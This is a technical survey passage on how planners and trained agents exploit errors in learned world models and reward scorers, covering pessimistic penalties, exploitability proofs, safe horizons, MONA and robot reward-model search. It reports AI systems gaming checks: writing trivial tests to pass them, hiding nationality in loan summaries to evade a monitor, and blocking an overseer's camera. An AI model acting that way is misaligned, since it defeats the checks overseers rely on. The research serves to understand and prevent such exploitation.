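A controller with 1,088 weights was enough to exploit the *Doom* model, but larger policies can make the problem worse. Arumugam and colleagues tested this in *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. They fitted a model to 40,000 recorded episodes, then used it to train policy networks with between 1 and 2,000 units in their hidden layer. Performance in the model kept improving with network size, so choosing a policy by its score there would have meant choosing the largest. In the actual environment, performance declined beyond about 250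 units.

In both experiments the search took place during training. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, studied a planner that searches while it acts. They trained a model of each of five simulated systems on 500 recorded episodes. In one system, the planner has to move a cup to catch a ball that hangs from it by a string. The planner compares 200 action sequences at a time and looks three quarters of a second ahead.

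The planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. For ordinary motions, the model predicted that the ball would collide with the cup's walls, but the search found an action sequence for which the model failed to predict the collision.

Lutter and colleagues compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did when it used a learned model. With the learned model, the most common difference was still zero for four of the five systems, including the ball in the cup, and the planner obtained only slightly less reward than with the true simulator. For the fifth system, a humanoid figure with many joints, the planner overestimated the reward at almost every step. It found actions that the model predicted would leave the figure floating in midair, and it failed the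 task.

Replanning probably limited the damage in the easier systems. If the ball hits the bottom of the cup, the next plan starts from the ball's real position. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a planner swings up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step are likely reasons.

A more accurate model is not always safer to plan with. When Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict further ahead, the average prediction error kept falling, but with very long training horizons the planner earned less reward on two of the systems. In the ball-in-a-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that used coarse time steps, although that model's error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The planner could succeed without exact predictions of where the ball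 would go after a bounce, but only if the model did not let the ball pass through the cup.

### A correct reward for impossible screens

An error in the world model can also make a correct reward function useless. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 points for a hit, or 20 for a bullseye.

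The world model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-5 block of pixels around it in the previous frame. For some pixels of a target, this block is too small to include the bullet arriving underneath, so the model predicts a malformed explosion. The reward function checks for the explosions that occur in the real game. It is right about every real screen, but it gives no reward for the malformed explosion. In the planner's predictions, shooting therefore loses a point and a hit gains nothing, and the planner does very badly.

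This fault hides a good plan, which is the reverse of a high-reward pocket, but it could as easily have made a bad plan look good. A reward function can be right about every screen that occurs in the real game and still give any value to screens that never occur there. No amount of testing on real screens would reveal the problem.

To fix this, Talvitie runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to predict the real game's rewards from the model's screens. The reward function then learns that the malformed explosion is worth 20 points. With this change, one version of the planner performed about as well as it would have with a perfect model.

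Talvitie also proves a bound for games without randomness and for planners that evaluate actions by trying random continuations. The average error in the predicted return over T steps is at most

E|R(s₁, a₁) − R̂(z₁, a₁)| + γE|R(s₂, a₂) − R̂(z₂, a₂)| + … + γᵀ⁻¹E|R(s_T, a_T) − R̂(z_T, a_T)|

Here E denotes an average, s is the real state, z is the state the model predicts after the same actions, R is the true reward and R̂ is the learned one. The bound does not require z to resemble s, so a model can predict the wrong state without misleading the planner, as long as the learned reward function gives that state the right reward. However, the method needs the real game for training, and the reward function it produces is specific to one faulty model.

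### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

A higher temperature makes the whole imagined game harder, including the parts that the model predicts well. A more selective defence is to reduce the reward only where the model is likely to be wrong. Two groups developed this idea in 2020 for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out.

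Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy in a learned model with the penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model could be about the next state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model cannot exceed its true return.

At each step, the gap between a policy's predicted return and its true return grows by γ times the difference in value between the next state the model predicts and the one that would really follow. Penalising the policy at every step for the largest possible difference therefore covers the whole gap. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a state's value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the estimated model error is multiplied by λ = γ/(1 − γ) to give the penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and even an estimated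 error of 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

Yu and colleagues choose λ by trying different values. To compute u, they train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

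*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a sliding penalty. It trains four networks and compares their predictions for each combination of state and action. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the combination counts as unknown. In the pessimistic model, an unknown combination sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

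Suppose the household robot compares two ten-step plans, ignoring discounting. In the first, it carries the mug using familiar movements, with a predicted reward of 1 per step and an uncertainty of 0.1. The second starts the same way but switches at the fifth step to an unfamiliar throwing motion, with a predicted reward of 4 per step and an uncertainty of 2. Both methods use these uncertainty figures, with λ = 2, a threshold of 1 and κ = 5.

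| Plan | Predicted return | With MOPO's penalty | With MOReL's HALT state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Throw, uncertainty detected | 28 | 3.2 | −17 |
| Throw, uncertainty missed | 28 | 26 | 28 |

If the ensemble detects the uncertainty, both methods score carrying the mug above throwing it, though under MOPO the robot would still throw it if λ were below about 1.6. MOReL's figure consists of five steps of ordinary reward, worth 8, followed by five steps at −5. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. In this example, a single uncertain step would subtract 4 points under MOPO but end the plan under MOReL.

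Both methods worked fairly well on simulated walking and hopping robots. MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. On the twelfth, which combined expert and mediocre hopping, MOPO scored 24 and the version without a penalty scored 56, on a scale where 100 is an expert. Simply copying the recorded behaviour scored 112.

A pessimistic agent could still go beyond the behaviour it had seen. In another test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and changed the reward to favour running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's return was 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 14 for MOPO without the penalty.

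Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies' real performance improved at first but could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggested that they were exploiting the model. With the HALT state, learning stayed stable, and a policy's return in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real return.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

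The last row of the table shows how the defence fails. The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same data and usually share the same design. If no mug in the recordings was thrown, they may all extrapolate the same way and confidently predict a safe landing. The penalty for throwing a mug is then too small. Ensembles of scorers have the same weakness.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured this in an ensemble of three world models. When the actions differed from those in the training data, the physical prediction error was 2.6 times as large by the tenth step, but the disagreement between the models was only 1.2 times as large, so a penalty based on disagreement would have risen much less than the error. Disagreement also can't reveal a change that is missing from the observations. If someone waxes the floor and the robot's observations don't show it, every network receives the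 same input as before and makes the same prediction.

Ensembles still help. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, the planner averaged the reward over the networks in the ensemble. Using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task for one type of model, and raised it by up to a fifth on the other systems where planning worked. But the planner still exploited the models, and Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not enough to prevent this.

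### Larger world models

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, whose world model has 2 billion parameters, more than 300 times as many as Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the real game during training. It learned only from recordings and from practice inside its model. It did better than agents that only copied the recorded play, so policies trained inside a world model can transfer to a far more complicated game than *Take Cover*.

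*RENEW* (2026) still calls exploitation the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with learned models. Much of the recent work concerns robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers train these controllers inside models that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a video model can generate plausible but physically wrong footage in which the robot appears to succeed, so that training rewards the robot for causing the error.

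Ha and Schmidhuber's random player died after about 210 steps on average, so their predictor was trained on thousands of deaths. Robot datasets, however, consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which *VLAW* (2026) identifies as one reason why world models are over-optimistic. Its remedy is to run the current policy on a real robot, add both successes and failures to the data, retrain the world model and repeat. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also alternates between improving the model and the policy, and includes recordings of near-successes so that the model learns to tell a success from a narrow failure.

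Ha and Schmidhuber had recommended a similar cycle for tasks too complex to learn from random play. This cycle corrects errors that all members of an ensemble share, because the real outcome contradicts them. However, the robot must actually fail before the model can learn from the failure, so the method is better suited to failures like dropping a block than to failures like hitting a person.

*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate how reliable each imagined sequence is, and gives unreliable ones less influence on the policy. The network learns from hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth in the generated images, and the paper acknowledges that these may miss some kinds of error. Further training would tend to favour the missed errors, since they still earn full reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether any defence can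 rule this out and proves how general the problem is.

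## A proof that imperfect models are exploitable, and how far ahead it is safe to plan

A world model can misjudge every policy's return and still lead a planner to the best one, provided that it ranks the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by ranking. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

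J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

J is a policy's expected return in reality, and Ĵ is its expected return in the model. If in the real living room carrying the mug earns more than throwing it, but in the model it earns less, carrying and throwing are a reversed pair.

The definition follows an earlier one for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the environment fixed and compares two reward functions. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is not hackable, because it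 never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

This second proxy is safe only if the robot either cleans a room for certain or doesn't clean it at all. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the bedroom, with a probability of 60%, has an expected value of 0.6 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, for certain, has a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can give any probability to any action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

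### Why almost any error reverses some pair

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the same for world models, but they needed a different argument. The proof for rewards relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of the rewards. An error in a world model changes how often the policy reaches each state, and such errors compound from one step to the next.

Their proof instead uses the effects of small changes to the policy. Suppose a robot has probability p of gripping the mug with both hands and probability q of taking the short route. The table shows how small changes affect the return, in hundredths of a point.

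| Change to the policy | In reality | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise p by one percentage point | +3 | +2 |
| Raise q by one percentage point | +1 | +2 |
| Lower p by one point and raise q by two | −1 | +2 |

Raising either probability helps, as the model predicts. The model's only error is in how much one is worth compared with the other, but this error makes the last change look like an improvement when it does harm. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair.

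If the gradient of the return, its direction of steepest increase, differs between the model and reality at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises the return in one and lowers it in the other, as in the table. To avoid this, the two gradients must point in the same direction at every policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model then ranks all policies exactly as reality does. Their proof uses the fact that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which means that agreement in a small region of policies extends to all policies.

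The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It excludes models that rank every policy correctly and cases in which all policies have the same return. The set of policies must also contain an *open subset*, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies meets this condition, as do the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting a planner to good policies therefore does not remove the reversed pairs. The policies that a small neural network can represent may not meet the condition, because the network can't adjust the probabilities in each state separately. In that case, the theorem does not establish whether a reversed pair exists.

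### Choosing from a short list

If the planner chooses from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues prove this by changing the true reward gradually until it would reverse some pair. Before two policies can swap places they have to tie, and a reward function that produces the first tie has lost a distinction without reversing anything. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more condition, which rules out a degenerate case.)

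This guarantee does not carry over to world models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with three policies. One earns a point at every step, one never earns anything, and one earns points in only one of the two states. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the model predicts about movement between the states. Every model therefore gives the same ranking, so no model can be safe while ranking them differently. The counterexample poses little problem for a planner, though, because no error about those movements could make it choose the wrong policy from the three.

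A finite list of policies has a more practical advantage. Leaving ties aside, there is a smallest difference in true return between policies on the list. A model whose error on every return is less than half that difference can't reverse the order of any pair. When policies vary continuously, there is no smallest difference, and only a perfect ranking is enough.

### Whether the planner finds the pair, and what it costs

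Many reversed pairs are therefore harmless. The two policies may differ by only a thousandth of a point, or both may be so bad that the planner would never choose either, as with throwing the mug at the window and throwing it at the television.

Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that are much better than the proxy suggests, which optimisation is unlikely to reach. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They chose a strict definition because researchers can't yet predict which policies a training run will pass through.

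*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the harm it does. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order does not count if the optimiser never selects from it, nor does a small loss of true reward if the policy is still better than the base policy.

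Search tends to select the harmful pairs, as it did with the first *Doom* controllers, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens or how large the loss is. To address the size of the loss, Bhamidipaty and colleagues weaken their definition.

### The safe horizon

They set a tolerance ε and count a reversal only if π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model. They then ask how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

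A planner's *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead it looks, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps. A reward ten steps away still counts for about a third of its value, so the horizon is not a cut-off. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is also the greatest possible return, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The model's error, δ, is the largest *total variation distance* between its predictions and reality for any state and action. This is the most by which the two can differ in the probability they give to any event at the next step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

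H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101 steps.

The proof starts from a known limit on how far a policy's return in the model can be from its real return. With h for the effective horizon, the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If π has a higher return than π′ by more than ε in reality, but a lower one by more than ε in the model, the model's errors in the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this reversal cannot happen if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

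The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a robot carries a mug and earns 1 point for every step on which the mug is intact. One grip is secure, and the other has a 1% chance of dropping the mug at each step. The model mixes up the two grips, so its prediction for any single step is off by only one percentage point. At an effective horizon of 11, the secure grip is worth 11 points and the loose one 10, but the model swaps these values. At a horizon of 101, the secure grip is worth 101 points and the loose one 50.5, so the same small error makes the planner lose half of the possible return.

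A tolerance of 1 point becomes a smaller share of the greatest possible return as the horizon grows, from 9% at 11 steps to 1% at 101. If the designer instead tolerates a reversal of 10% of the greatest possible return, the same equation gives very different horizons.

| Largest model error, δ | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 point | Matching discount factor | Safe horizon, tolerating 10% of the greatest return |
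|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 | 1,112 |

With a fixed tolerance, a model a hundred times as accurate allows a horizon about ten times as long. With a proportional tolerance, the horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

The planner can also lose more than the tolerance. Suppose the model scores a plan 0.1 points above the best one, but the plan is really 1.8 points worse. With a tolerance of 1, this doesn't count as a reversal, because the gap between the model's scores is too small. Within the safe horizon, the loss can be as much as 2B, which is 2 points in this case.

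Actual reversals may be much smaller than the formula allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this in a problem with three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a greatest possible return of 10. They report two exploitable models found by random search, with errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the formula allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. But they considered only policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state, and other policies might show larger reversals.

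The hardest part of using the formula is finding δ, the error for the worst state and action, including those that never occurred in the training data. A robot's model may be accurate to within 0.0001 for carrying and completely wrong about throwing. Then δ is 1, and the safe horizon is 2 steps. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. A model that always puts the mug a millimetre from its true position has an error of 1 if those positions count as different states, even though the difference rarely matters. An engineer therefore can't put the average prediction error into the formula and trust the answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise warns that a world model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone.

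### Looking less far ahead when data is scarce

Designers usually care about the long run, so a planner with a short horizon may neglect consequences that matter to them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this trade-off by separating the task's discount factor, γ_eval, which is used to measure how good a policy really is, from the planner's own discount factor, γ, which can be lower.

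A lower γ leaves the planner with fewer policies to choose from. With γ = 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so unless there are ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. With γ close to 1, many policies could be optimal under some model. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies could be. Arumugam and colleagues later found that the number appears to grow gradually with γ, so a designer can adjust it finely.

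Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − q, the planner's loss is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A|N/q) / 2n)

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could come out best, and n is the number of times the data records each action in each state. The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls as γ rises. The rest is the loss from planning with a faulty model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The formula is too loose to be used for choosing a discount factor. If γ_eval is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the first term alone is 90% of the greatest possible return.

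Their experiments are more informative. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions, and fitted models to between 5 and 50 recordings of ten random actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps. These problems probably favour short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and its effects soon fade. In other tasks the effects can last, as when a robot breaks a mug and it stays broken for the rest of the episode.

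Jiang and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the discount factor γ without knowing the real environment. They fit one model to part of the data, plan with it at several values of γ, and evaluate the resulting policies in a model fitted to the rest. This method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. It guards against chance errors from small samples but, like an ensemble, not against errors that the models share.

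A shorter horizon can also make matters worse when the fault is in the reward. With γ = 0.9, shoving the mug under the sofa once was worth 0.9 and putting it in the cupboard 0.66. With γ = 0.5, the figures are 0.5 and 0.06. The reward for the shove comes sooner, so a short-sighted robot favours it even more.

### Borrowing an overseer's foresight

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step and relies on an overseer for foresight. For each action, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training maximises this sum for each action separately, as if γ were 0.

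An agent trained this way has no reason to set up a trick that earns reward later, unless the overseer approves of the setup. In the mug loop, dragging the mug back out earns nothing immediately, and no sensible overseer would approve of it, so the agent doesn't learn the loop. The shove under the sofa earns a point immediately, so MONA prevents it only if the overseer's disapproval outweighs that point.

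Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were varied. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

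In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score because the model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the score was close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's stated nationality made little difference to the decisions.

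The last setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With MONA, it pushed in only one box.

In the grid, the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added noise to the scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, closer to the length at which it began blocking the camera. A later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), replaced the calculated scores with a learned overseer. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. So far there is good evidence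 that MONA removes the incentive for long tricks, but much less that an agent can do its job with the approval a designer could realistically provide.

The approval also has to be a prediction made without seeing the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

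MONA reduces performance wherever the agent could have found a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. But they prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would really do after each action, MONA's policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead, because people could still detect and patch most exploits.

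With γ = 0, predictions about later states have no effect on which action is best, so errors in a world model can't mislead the agent. Its choice then depends only on the reward and the approval score. If the approval comes from a learned scorer, the agent can still search for single actions that the scorer overrates.

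## A robot planner that searched against a learned reward

Engineers train learned reward models on comparisons because almost anyone can watch a robot make two attempts at opening a drawer and say which was better, while few people could write a formula for how well it did. Bakshi and Bose measured how searching against such a model affects a robot's true return. In most of their experiments, the planner predicted movement with the true simulator, so its mistakes in those experiments could not be due to a faulty world model.

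In one experiment, the learned reward matched a person's choices on 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. A planner that searched hard for the plans this reward rated highest left a drawer shut in all 20 runs. The policy the planner started from opened the drawer in all 10 runs without any search.

### Fitting a scorer to comparisons

The scorer is a small neural network that rates the robot's state and action at one time step. The sum of these ratings over a clip is the clip's score. To train the network, Bakshi and Bose used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

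P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is 50% if their scores are equal and 88% if A scores 2 points more. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When a person can't tell two clips apart, the training target is 50%, which pushes their scores closer together.

Engineers usually check a scorer by its *held-out accuracy*. They keep some comparisons out of the training data, 10% in this case, and count how often the scorer's ranking of those pairs matches the labels.

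### How MPPI chooses an action

The planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (*MPPI*). Williams, Drews and colleagues used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track (*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, 2017). Their computer could compare 1,200 plans, each covering 2.5 seconds of driving, 40 times a second. Engineers have since applied MPPI to quadrotors and robot arms, according to *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026).

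Like other sampling-based planners, MPPI adds random noise to a starting plan to produce N variations and predicts the return of each. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, instead of picking the best one. The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan.

A plan's weight is proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ), where Ĵ is its predicted return and λ is the temperature. At a temperature of 3, three plans with predicted returns of 10, 9 and 7 get weights of 48%, 34% and 18%. At 0.01, the best plan gets almost all the weight, so the planner picks the highest-scoring of its N plans, which is called *best-of-N selection*. At a very high temperature, all plans count equally, so there is no search.

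Averaging two good plans, such as steering left and steering right around an obstacle, could produce a bad one. Bakshi and Bose found that averaging reduced performance only slightly on most of their tasks.

The planner compared 256 plans at a time, each 20 steps long. Its starting plan was the actions of its reference policy, a *cloned policy* (a network trained to copy recorded behaviour). In the paper, gentle search means a temperature of 3 and hard search means 0.01.

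### What harder search did

Two of the tasks involve simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. For these, the researchers used 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. In the other main tasks, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program supplied most of the labels for these tasks, with deliberate mistakes on about one pair in eight. The researchers labelled some of the drawer and plate pairs themselves.

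The table gives true returns, averaged over 10 or 20 runs. In the last column, the planner used the true reward instead of a scorer.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planner | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
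| Drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, gentle search improved on the cloned policy, but hard search did much worse than the cloned policy alone. Hard search with the true reward more than doubled the cloned policy's return, so the learned reward caused the failure. Hopper is weaker evidence, because hard search reduced return even with the true reward. The hopper usually fell over before the episode ended, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead often can't predict the fall.

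More labels made search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. Search also helped on the window task with every number of labels, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan did little harm on this task, and selecting plans with the scorer raised the return by more than the noise lowered it. Search made no real difference on a button-pressing task.

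Hard search still reduced the return when the planner used a learned world model in place of the simulator, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. A scorer that used camera images was more vulnerable than one that used the simulator's state. The two had almost the same held-out accuracy, but with the image scorer, hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### Pairs that a person could not tell apart

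The human labels for the drawer were nearly all correct. One author compared 300 pairs of clips, shown in random order, and could not decide on 55 of them. On the other 245, the author's choices matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

Bakshi and Bose then retrained the scorer on the same pairs, with the true ranking in place of the author's judgements. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they removed 55 pairs at random. But when they removed the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct.

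The labels therefore lacked the order of the closest pairs. The planner needs to make similarly fine distinctions, because its 256 plans are all variations on one plan. Skipping the hardest comparisons also makes the labels look more reliable, since agreement is higher on the easy ones.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out data. Bakshi and Bose then tested it on the plans the planner was choosing between, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true returns. If scores and returns are both normally distributed, a scorer with this correlation ranks about 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

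The labelled clips ranged from clean attempts to very noisy ones, so many pairs were probably easy to rank. A scorer that ranks easy pairs correctly may still be useless for choosing between similar options. For example, it might be able to tell a tidy room from a messy one but be unable to pick the better of two similar grips on a mug.

The usual checks can also make a scorer look worse than it is. The Hopper scorer's ratings correlated at just 0.08 with the true reward at individual steps of the labelled data, but at 0.66 with the true return on the planner's own plans.

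Researchers have found the same weakness in reward models for language models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, describe two reward models of matched accuracy. One gave high scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained on it invented details about things that don't exist in at least 97% of tests. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. Measures that account for the harm each error does usually predict how well the policy performs better than accuracy does, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that even these measures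 can correlate weakly with performance.

### An unvisited corner and a missed handle

With synthetic drawer labels, harder search raised the scorer's rating of the completed episodes while their true return fell. In one recorded run, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that it had never visited in the labelled data and stayed there. The corner is a high-reward pocket in the scorer, and Bakshi and Bose regard it as a case of extremal Goodhart.

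With human labels, and on the plate task, the scorer's rating of the completed episodes fell along with their true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, where each plan's apparent advantage disappears when the planner replans. In a recorded run with human labels, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

An engineer who logged the scorer's ratings could notice the second problem, because the ratings get worse. The ratings improve in the corner, so someone has to watch the arm to notice the problem there. The researchers present these explanations as interpretations of the data and have not proved them.

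### The earlier result in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured the effect of search strength in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against these proxies by either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

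They measured search strength by the Kullback–Leibler (*KL*) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. This is zero if the two give every answer the same probability, and grows as the optimised policy favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-N selection it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

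- Best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The experiments also do not account for differences between the gold model's judgements and what people want.

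Bakshi and Bose found that their robot results fit a curve of the same shape as the best-of-N formula, where d is how far the planner's weights have moved from equal weights. True return peaked at a distance of about 1.2 on HalfCheetah and 1.0 on Hopper. On the plate task, and on the drawer with 500 labels, the curve sloped downwards from the start, so even a little search lowered true return. The drawer's starting slope became positive at about 1,200 labels.

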